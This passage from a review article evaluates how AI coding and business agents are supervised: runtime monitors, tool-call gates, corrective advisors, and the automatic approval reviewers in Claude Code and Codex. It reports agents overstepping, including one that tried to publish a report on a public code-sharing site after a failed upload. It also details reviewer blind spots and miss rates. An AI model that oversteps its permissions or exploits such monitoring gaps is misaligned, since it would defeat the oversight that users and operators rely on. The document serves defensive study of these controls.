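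The researchers knew of two defects in the system. It looked for invoice fields in every document, even a bank statement. The part that should have compared documents received nothing to compare, so it reported no errors in any run.

Eight monitors, all using fixed rules or statistics, examined the system's telemetry and produced 10,453 findings:

| Scope of the monitor | What it looks for | Findings | Sent to people |
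|---|---|---|---|
| Within one run | Missing fields and unusual documents | 10,136 | 0 |
| Across runs | Runs that differ from the others | 97 | 23 |
| Structural | Expected documents that the system did not process | 220 | 220 |

Monitors at different scopes found different problems. One monitor within runs produced 10,057 findings, about 46 per run, because the system kept looking for invoice fields in the wrong documents. Monitors across runs found irregular effects, such as unusually incomplete extraction, in 41 per cent of runs. The structural monitor raised one flag in every run. The scopes are less clearly separated than they appear in the table, since 74 of the 97 cross-run findings came from a timing check that Boston and colleagues elsewhere list as working within runs.

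Triage by urgency left 243 findings (2.3 per cent) for people, but 220 of them came from a fault in the test. The simulator had counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system, so the structural monitor expected 20 documents when only ten existed. Boston and colleagues disclose this and calculate that, without that monitor, people would receive 23 of 10,233 findings, or about 0.2 per cent.

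Neither percentage shows that the triage was right. Each monitor had a suggested severity set in advance, which determined where its findings went. No independent auditors checked whether the 23 findings deserved attention or whether the rest could safely wait. The invoice defect, a real fault that affected every run, went entirely to automatic tracking. A person needs to see that defect once, so a better triage system would group the 10,057 findings and send one report.

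Boston and colleagues expected the monitors' output to vary more in runs with planted errors than in clean runs, but they found no difference. They conclude that the structural defects hid the errors. That is plausible, because the system mishandled documents in the same way whether or not they contained an error. However, the monitors might be unable to find such errors even in a working system. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers would have to repair the defects and repeat the test, which they leave for later work.

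### Failures in a graph of agents

Agents that use each other's output can pass on each other's mistakes. *Recursive Governance* models a bank's 17 agents as a graph with 15 links, each running from one agent to another that depends on it. If an agent fails its behavioural test, the system blocks every agent downstream. In the simulation, a forced failure of the trade-execution agent blocked six others and left ten running.

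The number six follows from the graph and the blocking rule, as the paper acknowledges, so any correct implementation would produce it. None of the simulated agents did any work, so the result cannot show how often one agent's bad output would mislead the next. The rule would also deprive the bank of two safeguards just as its trading agent failed, because the six blocked agents include the position-limit monitor and the agent that sends alerts about breached limits.

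The simulation also tested a drift monitor, with more useful results. The monitor turns an agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For the bank's highest-risk agents, it compares the average vector of 500 approved runs with the average of the latest 100. The simulation used random vectors instead of vectors made from real reasoning.

Designers often choose an alert threshold by repeatedly splitting the approved runs into two halves and measuring how far apart the two averages fall by chance. If only 5 per cent of these differences exceed the threshold, it should give false alarms 5 per cent of the time. But in the simulation, a threshold set this way flagged about 90 per cent of the highest-risk agents that were behaving normally.

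The cause is a mismatch in sample sizes. The chance variation in such a comparison is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the numbers of runs in the two averages:

- Calibration with two halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
- Monitoring in use: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The variation in the monitor's data is therefore 50 per cent greater than its threshold allows for. With vectors of 128 numbers, chance distances cluster closely around their average, so the increase pushes nearly all of them above the threshold. After calibration with samples of 500 and 100, all ten normal agents stayed below the threshold, and all seven agents with artificial drift exceeded it.

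The perfect score is weak evidence, because the artificial drift was large enough to put every affected agent at more than three times its threshold. The calibration error matters more because it could affect any drift monitor that compares a large baseline with a small recent sample, and a company might not notice it until the alerts began. The corrected method still assumes that normal work resembles the approved runs and that recent runs are independent, so it could also give too many false alarms in practice.

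### What ten safe cases can show

A tool's interface may change after an operator approves the tool. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a gate that compares each tool call with a stored contract for the approved version. The gate runs ten checks, including checks of the tool's name and version, the caller's permissions, the input format and any declared side effects.

Gupta tested the gate on 35 constructed faults and ten safe calls. It flagged all 35 faults, blocking 29, holding three for review and issuing warnings for three oversized inputs, which would still have gone through. A simpler gate that checked only the input format caught eight of the faults.

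Switching off individual checks showed which cases depended on them. Without the version check, for example, the gate missed three faults. Switching off the check for altered specification files made no difference, because none of the 45 cases tested it. In a separate exercise, Gupta found that the gate does not detect changes to those files until it restarts.

The gate blocked none of the ten safe calls. To see how little that reveals, let p be the true chance that it blocks an acceptable call. If the ten calls are an independent random sample of acceptable calls, the chance of no false blocks is (1 − p)^10. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

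(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The result is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate as high as about 26 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent bound. At that rate, the gate would wrongly block nearly 2,600 of the repository agent's 9,950 acceptable calls in a month. The gate may be far better, but ten cases are too few to show it. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would require 299 safe calls without a false block.

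Repeating the same cases does not strengthen the evidence. Gupta's 900 evaluations are 45 cases run under 20 combinations of settings, and the gate always gives the same answer to the same input in the same setting. Gupta also warns that the results do not give a false alarm rate for real work. The ten safe calls are not a random sample, so the true rate could exceed 26 per cent if real work contains many unusual but acceptable calls.

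For the 35 detected faults, the formula gives an upper bound of about 8 per cent on the share of faults the gate fails to flag. This bound is even less informative because the faults came from categories the gate was built to recognise. A tool could keep its name and read-only label while its hidden code began to change records. Gupta acknowledges that a call to such a tool can pass the gate, and more tests from the existing categories would not reveal the problem.

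### Who writes the failures, the rules and the scoring

The same people usually supply most parts of these tests:

| Test | Source of the failures | What ran | What determined the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI9, from Wang and colleagues | Gemini, following the designers' prompts | Written scenarios and logs | Gemini, applying the designers' scoring rules |
| Drift simulation, from Rath | Unpublished equations | Simulated workflows | Rath's index and simulated task results |
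| Company audits, from Boston and colleagues | Planted errors and two known defects | An unfinished agent system | The researchers' monitors and severity labels |
| Agent graph, from *Recursive Governance* | One forced failure and artificial drift | A graph and random vectors | The paper's blocking rule and drift threshold |
| ToolContractGate, from Gupta | 35 constructed faults | The gate, without an agent | Labels attached to the cases in advance |

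This can inflate the scores even if nobody cheats. Designers will probably write both a rule and a test for each failure they think of, and will write neither for the failures they overlook. Using a language model to write the tests adds variety, but the designer still writes its prompts. Yu and colleagues' replay of their own recorded episodes had the same weakness.

In a more independent test, a separate team would write the failures without seeing the rules, and the safe cases would come from real logs. Gupta proposes replaying real tool calls labelled by independent reviewers, then running a trial in shadow mode, where the gate records what it would have blocked but lets every call proceed. An operator can then count false alarms without interrupting anyone's work.

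Constructed tests remain useful before that stage. They can check that software follows its specification, and they can include failures too rare or dangerous to wait for. Because the correct answers are known, they can also expose a monitor that does not work. If a supervisor misses errors its own designers planted, that needs an explanation before deployment. Catching them all is often less informative, because the test may only have included failures the supervisor was built to catch.

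## Controlled experiments with working agents

Comparing how real models perform real tasks with and without a supervisor is a stronger test than a constructed case. Most of these experiments cover one task at a time. A few also change the agent's surroundings after it has learned the task, which is closer to conditions after deployment.

### Tracing an action back to the request

Suppose a user tells a payment agent to request $30 from Daniel. The agent could choose the wrong tool and send Daniel money, or choose the right tool and ask for $300. A vaguer instruction creates another kind of error. If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent might pay it when the user wanted to decline it. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a gate called ProvenanceGuard that looks for these three errors in turn:

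1. **Tool.** A language model judges whether the tool's documentation fits the current step of the agent's plan.
2. **Parameters.** The model separates values that should come from the context, such as an amount, from text that the agent has to compose, such as the body of an email. Each value of the first kind must follow from the request or from earlier tool results. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
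3. **Interpretation.** The model looks for different actions that would all pass the first two checks. If it finds more than one, the request was too vague to act on, and the gate blocks the call so that the agent can ask the user.

The last stage hides the agent's proposed action from the model, which makes the model less likely to rationalise the agent's choice. The gate doesn't apply to tools that only read information. ContrAgent enforces rules that an operator wrote in advance, whereas ProvenanceGuard needs no task-specific rules but relies on a model's judgement at every stage.

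She and her colleagues tested the gate with 11 models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. The Agent-SafetyBench runs mostly involve requests with missing information, and two of the researchers labelled them by hand. The WorkBench runs involve office tasks with a known correct sequence of actions. They compared the gate with a model judge that received definitions of the three errors and gave a verdict in a single step, and with a single prompt containing all of ProvenanceGuard's checks.

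| Average over 11 models | Model as judge | Checks in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, Agent-SafetyBench (148 misaligned runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Miss rate, WorkBench (62 misaligned runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| False alarm rate, Agent-SafetyBench (34 acceptable runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Interruptions of successful runs, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

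Much of the improvement in the miss rate comes from telling the model what evidence to look for. Splitting the checks into stages helps most on vague requests, and it also reduces interruptions on WorkBench. Not all of those interruptions are false alarms, because an agent can succeed on a vague request by guessing right.

With some strong models, ProvenanceGuard interrupted fewer successful runs than the simple judge but missed more misaligned ones, a trade-off the averages do not show. With GPT-5 on WorkBench, the simple judge missed 2.3 per cent of misaligned runs and interrupted 45 per cent of successful ones, while ProvenanceGuard missed 7.4 per cent and interrupted 13 per cent. The pattern was the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were only 62 misaligned runs, so the extra misses could be due to chance, but an operator guarding against irreversible damage might still prefer the simple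 judge.

The false alarm rate rose for eight of the 11 models on Agent-SafetyBench. None of the increases was statistically significant, but She and colleagues warn that 34 acceptable runs are too few to rule out a real increase.

The recorded runs averaged about two steps, and no agent had to continue after a block, so the test measures the gate's verdicts, not whether a blocked agent would ask a useful question or try another route to the same mistake. The recordings also contained no plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them. The reconstruction matters because the gate doesn't check whether the agent's plan is correct. For example, if the repository agent's plan wrongly includes deleting a release branch, the deletion tool still fits that step.

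Each case took 3.6 model calls on average and cost about 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the simple judge. The delay averaged 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on a local machine. Such delays are tolerable before a bank transfer but slow for an agent that edits hundreds of files.

### Fixed rules that trigger advice

A supervisor can also help an agent recover. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, argue that the model that gives advice should not also judge whether a run is in trouble, because a model asked for advice tends to find something to correct. Their system, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to make that judgment.

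LivePlan supervises SWE-agent, an open-source programming agent whose instructions set out a plan: find the fault, reproduce it, patch the code and validate the patch. Before each action, LivePlan adds the proposed step to a graph of the agent's actions and a record of the phases it has been through. It then looks for ten warning signs, which lead to two kinds of response:

- If the agent skips a phase or goes round in a loop, LivePlan refuses the action and sends advice. It allows the action after five refusals in a row, so that the run does not stall.
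- If the agent repeats an earlier action or spends more than seven steps in one phase, LivePlan lets it continue but adds advice.

A stronger model gives the advice if at least five steps have passed since it last did so. Otherwise LivePlan sends a standard message. The stronger model suggests only the next step, because a mistake in a detailed plan can mislead the agent for the rest of the run.

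Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan on two benchmarks built from real software issues, where a task counts as solved if the agent's patch passes the project's tests. These are the results for the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the harder of the two:

| Model running the agent | Solved without a supervisor | Solved with advice every five steps | Solved with LivePlan | Cost per task, without and with LivePlan |
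|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | $0.05, $0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | $0.78, $1.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | $0.24, $0.24 |

Part of the gain comes from the help of a better model, since GPT-5.2 advised both DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third column gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same advisors on a fixed schedule. LivePlan scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than this scheduled advice. Of the tasks that the three models had solved without help, they failed 2, 2 and 7 with LivePlan, compared with 16, 11 and 17 with scheduled advice.

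Agents vary from run to run, so Liu and colleagues ran the unsupervised agent twice and repeated the comparison on the tasks where it gave the same result both times. They describe LivePlan's advantage on these tasks as comparable, but it shrank from 12.3 to 7.2 points for DeepSeek-V3, from 15.2 to 9.9 for Gemini and from 5.5 to 3.4 for MiniMax. Some shrinkage is expected, because this selection removes the borderline tasks where a little advice could change the result. The smaller figures are still a more cautious estimate of what LivePlan adds.

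A warning from LivePlan is a weak predictor of whether a run will fail. On SWE-bench Pro, the rules triggered the advisor in 83 per cent of MiniMax's runs, although MiniMax could solve more than half of the tasks alone. Frequent warnings do little harm when they only produce brief advice, but they would be a serious problem if each one stopped the agent for human review.

### Changing how often the monitor looks

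Fixed rules can also miss a failure completely. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, a separate team from the designers of MI9) reports a test of LivePlan on the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite. The agent failed on 152 of them, and LivePlan gave no advice in 35 of those failures. In these 35, the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem, all of which can happen while an agent goes through the expected phases in the expected order.

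Cadence therefore uses a language model to inspect the run, and varies the time between inspections. At each inspection, the model reads the steps taken since the last inspection and the agent's proposed action. If the run looks broadly healthy, Cadence lets the action go ahead and gives the agent advice for later steps. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the action and tells the agent to try again.

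The first inspection comes at step 5. Each healthy verdict lengthens the interval by two steps, up to a maximum of 20, and each discarded action resets it to 5. In a healthy run, the first four inspections would come at steps 5, 12, 21 and 32. If Cadence discarded the action at step 21, the next inspection would come at step 26.

The main experiment ran two agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first, mini-swe-agent, has only a command line, while the second, Moatless, has 11 structured tools for jobs such as searching and editing. GPT-5.2 was the monitor.

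| Supervisor | Solved, mini-swe-agent | Tokens per task | Solved, Moatless | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 1.42 million | 24.0% | 0.32 million |
| Inspection every five steps | 34.0% | 1.75 million | 30.7% | 0.39 million |
| LivePlan | 26.7% | 1.47 million | 35.3% | 0.51 million |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 1.03 million | 39.7% | 0.48 million |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the counts include the monitor's tokens. Cadence reduced the total on mini-swe-agent because the runs became shorter, but raised it by half on Moatless. The monitor's tokens may cost more than the agent's, so these totals do not convert directly into money.

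LivePlan's results depend heavily on the agent. Liu and colleagues found that it beat scheduled advice with all three models. In the Cadence experiment, it beat scheduled advice on Moatless but clearly lost to it on mini-swe-agent, whose free-form commands are harder to match to fixed rules. Each team's system came first in its own experiment, but Cadence's lead over LivePlan on Moatless was not statistically significant.

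Cadence's variable schedule mainly reduces the number of inspections. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with an inspection every three steps, the agent needed twice as many inspections and solved 45.7 per cent of tasks instead of 42.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The power to discard an action had a larger effect on success. When Cadence could only give advice, the share of solved tasks fell to 35 per cent.

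Stronger agents have less to gain from supervision. When GPT-5-mini ran mini-swe-agent, Cadence raised the agent's success rate only from 48.3 to 53 per cent and used about 30 per cent more tokens. The agent's runs were short, so Cadence had fewer chances to intervene.

Wang and colleagues also examined 284 failures that remained under Cadence. In half of them the monitor misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice, and in 39 per cent the agent accepted good advice but carried out only part of it. A better monitor would not prevent the failures in that second group. They suggest keeping a checklist of the problems raised and refusing the final submission until the agent has dealt with them all.

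### Task success and safety

LivePlan and Cadence both make agents better at fixing software, but neither experiment measured whether the agents became safer. The benchmarks count a patch as successful if it passes the tests, even if the agent also changed files that the user had told it to leave alone. Tang and colleagues found that broken constraints like this were the largest category of misalignment in real coding sessions.

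Improving an agent's task performance can also make it safer in some respects. For example, LivePlan blocks an agent from submitting a patch it hasn't validated, which should remove one cause of false claims that the work is finished. Liu and colleagues found fewer such shortcuts in the completed runs. But advice that pushes an agent to finish could also encourage it to work around a permission restriction, and an experiment that measures only solved tasks would count that as an improvement.

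ProvenanceGuard's test measures unauthorised and unjustified actions more directly, but it does not measure how much useful work an agent completes under the gate. This matters because a gate could achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking every action. To compare a gate with an advisor, researchers would need to run both on the same live tasks and count solved tasks, broken constraints and interruptions.

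All three experiments also start each task fresh. The LivePlan runs averaged between 24 and 58 steps, which is long enough for loops and forgotten instructions, but each run ends with one patch. Nothing the agent learned or wrote down carries over to the next task, and the tools and the model stay the same throughout. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about agents that work for months while their surroundings change.

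### Programs that fail without raising an alarm

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied automation in which an agent writes a program for a recurring job, improves it over several rounds of testing, and then leaves it to run alone. This is cheaper than calling a model at every step, but nobody is watching when conditions change, so the program needs checks that detect a failure and call the agent back.

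The experiment used five environments: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, a survival game called Craftax, a simulated computing service that adds and removes capacity, and AppWorld, where the program compiles a daily report from several applications. Agents based on up to seven models wrote the programs, and for some program formats they were instructed to include checks on whatever their rules relied on. Cao and colleagues then altered the environments, for example by changing what an action did or delaying information. Separate model sessions that had not seen the programs wrote most of these changes. A program counted as failing if its performance fell below half its original level.

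The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52 per cent of the failures in Seaquest, 55 per cent in Kangaroo, 64 per cent in the computing service and 89 per cent in AppWorld. They caught all the failures in Craftax, but there were only eight.

One Seaquest program shows how a sensible check can miss a failure. The player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and the program checked that the diver count went up whenever the submarine reached one. In the altered game, the divers swam away. The submarine never reached a diver, so the check never ran, and the program raised no alarm while its rescues fell to zero.

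The agents could write better monitors when asked for one separately. On the same 168 Seaquest failures, a monitor that the agent wrote on request missed 27 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the checks inside the program. The table also includes two monitors that the researchers designed. One raises an alarm when the number of rescues falls below half its normal average, and the other checks for any departure from 20 normal runs.

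| Monitor in Seaquest | Failures missed | Alarms after a change that left the program working | Alarms with no change at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own checks | 52% | 23% | 21% |
| Monitor written on request | 27% | 8% | 1% |
| Count of rescues | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Any departure from normal runs | 5% | 69% | 3% |

The two alarm rates for the requested monitor cover all 40 Seaquest programs, including 20 that had no checks of their own. The last row shows the drawback of treating every change as a problem, which MI9's drift detection also risks. Counting rescues is much simpler and nearly as sensitive, but it works only if the program can detect when it has succeeded, which it could not do in AppWorld.

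Asking for a separate monitor helps less with weaker models. In the computing service, the requested monitors missed none of the failures for Codex and 5 per cent for Claude Code, but 47 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and 62 per cent for Mistral-Medium-3.5.

The instructions made a large difference to Codex. When Cao and colleagues explained that only a failed check would call the agent back, the share of failures missed by new programs fell from 69 to 6 per cent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 per cent in AppWorld. The Seaquest programs now checked that rescues kept happening. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed between 84 and 100 per cent of failures. Asking for the widest possible coverage produced Seaquest monitors that raised false alarms in 99.8 per cent of unchanged games.

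Detection mattered more than repair because Codex was good at repairs. When the researchers called it back without telling it what had changed, it fixed 69 of 77 unnoticed failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the computing service and all 55 in AppWorld. To see what late detection costs, they replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which a change made the program fail. Total performance, as a share of what the program would have achieved with no change, was:

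- 35 per cent if nothing called the agent
- 46 per cent with the program's own checks
- 79 per cent with the monitor written on request
- 86 per cent with a call on the day of the change

Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer, while keeping the program's own checks, would have added only about one percentage point. Part of the gap between monitors arises because the replay allowed only one repair, so a monitor that raised a false alarm before the change had no repair left for the change itself.

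It is less certain how many failures the checks miss than that they miss some. Five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures across all programs, and few programs in the other areas had checks. After allowing for both limits, Cao and colleagues could be confident only for AppWorld that the checks missed more than half of failures. They chose the definition of failure for AppWorld after seeing early results, but a second study, with new programs and a definition fixed in advance, gave a similar miss rate. The ten-day figures come from recorded sessions, so they show the effect of timing but not how a live agent would behave after several repairs.

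### Keeping lasting changes under human control

The improvement process in that experiment kept a new version only if it did the task better. It did not consider the quality of the checks, which could stay poor while the scores rose. Research from 2025 on self-evolving agents uses "misevolution" for a wider danger, in which an agent's own improvements lead it to behave harmfully. Cao and colleagues did not test for harmful behaviour, so their results are not evidence of misevolution. They do show that a rising task score is not reliable evidence of good supervision.

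A problem can also outlast a single task through an agent's memory. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that an unwanted goal can persist this way despite audits.

One response is to leave the agent alone and put every lasting correction in a separate layer that people control. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, a design from Google Cloud, do this for agents that follow business rules, such as those for processing invoices. The rules are in a plain-language book that both staff and software can read. Each case goes through the following loop:

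1. **Action.** The agent processes the invoice, and the system keeps its original output.
2. **Investigation.** An investigator compares the decision with the rule book, using fixed checks where it can and a language model elsewhere. A compliance score below 60 per cent stops the case.
3. **Correction.** Fixed conditions look for errors that the system has seen before. If one matches, the system changes a field directly or asks a model to revise part of the output.
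4. **Learning.** An expert who spots a new kind of error describes it in ordinary language. A learning agent turns the description into a proposed rule, and the system tests its format and its effect on other cases.
5. **Approval.** The rule takes effect only after the expert approves it. Permanent changes to the agent or the rule book need approval from several people.

Suppose a company starts accepting one supplier's invoices without a purchase order. An expert could add or remove that exception without waiting for an engineer to alter the agent. The test on other cases matters because a rule written for one invoice might wrongly approve many others.

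The investigator reports a violation found by the model only if three separate checks agree. This reduces false alarms, but it can also miss real violations. If the checks are independent and each detects 80 per cent of real violations, all three will agree on only 51 per cent of them. If each check wrongly flags 10 per cent of acceptable cases, all three will wrongly flag 0.1 per cent. Three runs of the same model will probably share some errors, so both effects should be smaller in practice.

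Omran and colleagues provide an open-source implementation for invoices, which they present as a demonstration that the whole framework works and is ready for adoption. The implementation shows that a company can build the loop, but not how the loop affects errors. The best way to measure that effect is to compare the agent with and without its learned rules on new invoices that were not used to write those rules. The comparison should run long enough for the business rules to change, because a change can make a learned exception wrong, and the correction layer will keep applying it until someone notices.

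## Measurements of automatic reviewers in coding products

Most of the experiments so far used tasks that researchers had chosen. Anthropic's auto mode in Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex are automatic reviewers in products that developers use every day. In both, a second model takes over approving the agent's riskier actions. Some of the published figures come from ordinary work, which benchmarks don't measure, but the companies that sell the products produced most of the figures.

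### Approval fatigue

Without such a reviewer, a coding agent stops to ask the developer for approval before it runs most commands. People who see dozens of these requests a day tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent.

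Most approval requests are for harmless commands that an attentive developer would approve too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The ways people avoid the requests are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had the same blanket rule for Python.

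Evidence from outside the two companies is consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The share was almost as high among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 per cent) as among the others (67 per cent). Awareness of the risks didn't seem to help either, as the share was 70 per cent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among those who knew of none. The volunteers reported their own behaviour, and the team kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and automated ones, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

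### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for customers on one of its business plans. Auto mode sorts each tool call into one of three tiers:

1. Reading and searching go ahead at once, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead without review, because the developer can inspect and undo them through version control.
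3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, new subagents and changes outside the project.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, because an agent could talk it into a bad decision. It also does not see the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain a prompt injection. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic tried giving the reviewer the agent's explanations and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at catching agents that overstepped.

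Without the results, the reviewer can't determine whether an agent that cancels job abc123 after a user says "cancel my job" looked up the ID or invented it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the reviewer now also receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard work, information about whether the project has unsaved changes.

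The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick one-word verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the verdict is to block, the same model receives the same material again and reasons before deciding. Auto mode blocks an action only if both verdicts are to block, so it raises fewer false alarms than the first stage alone would but lets more harmful actions through, as with the three checks in *Agent Gym*.

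Much of the reviewer's work is judging what the user has consented to. In Anthropic's configuration guide, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. A few actions, such as sending private data outside the company, are prohibited whatever the user says.

The reviewer also takes into account limits that the user states in conversation. If the repository agent's user has told it never to touch a release branch, the reviewer should block the deletion. But the reviewer looks for that message again at every check, and the message can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must be guaranteed.

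After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without working around the block. In one case inside the company, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next.

After the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user. It originally ended unattended runs, which have no user to ask, at that point. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action. This suits overnight runs, but it removes a limit on how often a persistent agent can try again.

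### How Auto-review decides

Codex first limits its agent with a sandbox, which by default lets it read files, edit those in specified folders and run local commands, but blocks network access. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that a separate Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond these limits, such as contacting a website or editing a file elsewhere on the computer. Turning on Auto-review changes who answers these requests but does not change the sandbox.

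This reviewer sees more than the one in auto mode. It reads the user's requests, tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can run its own read-only checks. It could therefore look up who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it, but it is also exposed to hostile text in tool results.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reading, most edits in the project folder, actions covered by the user's narrow rules | Everything the sandbox permits |
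| Actions that reach the reviewer | Most shell commands, web requests, new subagents, changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and results |
| What it does not see | Agent's explanations, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
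| Repeated refusals | The user takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

When Codex's automatic reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer still checks that attempt and can refuse it again if company policy forbids the action.

Both designs review only some of an agent's actions. For example, if an agent used its editing tool to overwrite a good source file in the project folder, neither reviewer would normally examine the change.

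### Anthropic's first figures

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Missed, 52 real cases of overstepping | Missed, 1,000 synthetic cases |
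|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 810 of 850 false alarms, but it also accounts for more than half of the missed oversteps. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to force-push.

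Anthropic calls 17 per cent "the honest number", but it rests on very few cases. Nine misses in 52 gives a share p of 0.173. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, calculates the range of true miss rates compatible with that result. With n = 52 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074

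= 9.4 per cent and 29.7 per cent

The true miss rate could therefore be anywhere between about one in eleven and nearly one in three. This range is valid only for an independent random sample of oversteps, but the 52 cases include only those that somebody noticed, and a person may notice the same obvious signs as the reviewer. Anthropic also used these cases in designing the reviewer, to adjust its first stage and decide what it should see. The miss rate might well be higher on new cases.

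The first-stage figure of 6.6 per cent can't be a simple count of one verdict per case, because three misses in 52 would be 5.8 per cent and four would be 7.7 per cent. Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The false alarm rate was measured on a much larger sample. At 0.4 per cent per call, a run of 200 calls would still have a 55 per cent chance of at least one needless refusal if the errors were independent. This is tolerable in auto mode because a refusal usually means one retry for the agent and doesn't end the run. But the 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's own staff, and a company with unfamiliar servers and tools could see more refusals until it specified which ones the reviewer should trust.

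Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approval requests, but arguably worse for those who had read each one carefully.

### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 of them.
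- After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue.
- After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. Auto-review reduced this to three stops, a 240-fold reduction that OpenAI rounds to roughly 200. The snapshot is only illustrative, and the ratio depends on the sandbox settings. A more permissive sandbox would produce fewer requests, so Auto-review would prevent fewer interruptions.

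These figures measure convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would cause even fewer stops. The 99.1 per cent approval rate comes from actions that users had already approved, so it shows how often Auto-review agreed with them. It would be a good measure of false alarms if those users had checked every request, but the company introduced Auto-review partly because users often don't check.

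OpenAI tested safety separately, mostly with synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. Auto-review missed 9.7 per cent of cases in which the agent overstepped, such as by weakening security settings or deleting something irreversibly. It missed 0.7 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal passwords or upload data. When OpenAI included attacks that deleted or altered data, the miss rate for prompt injection rose to 9.8 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious, and that the researchers often judged them that way too.

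On the hard version of another test, MonitoringBench, Auto-review missed 3.9 per cent of the harmful runs. A run counted as caught if Auto-review would have refused any action in it, which is easier than identifying the harmful action. OpenAI does not give the number of cases in any of these tests, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty as they can for Anthropic's 52 cases.

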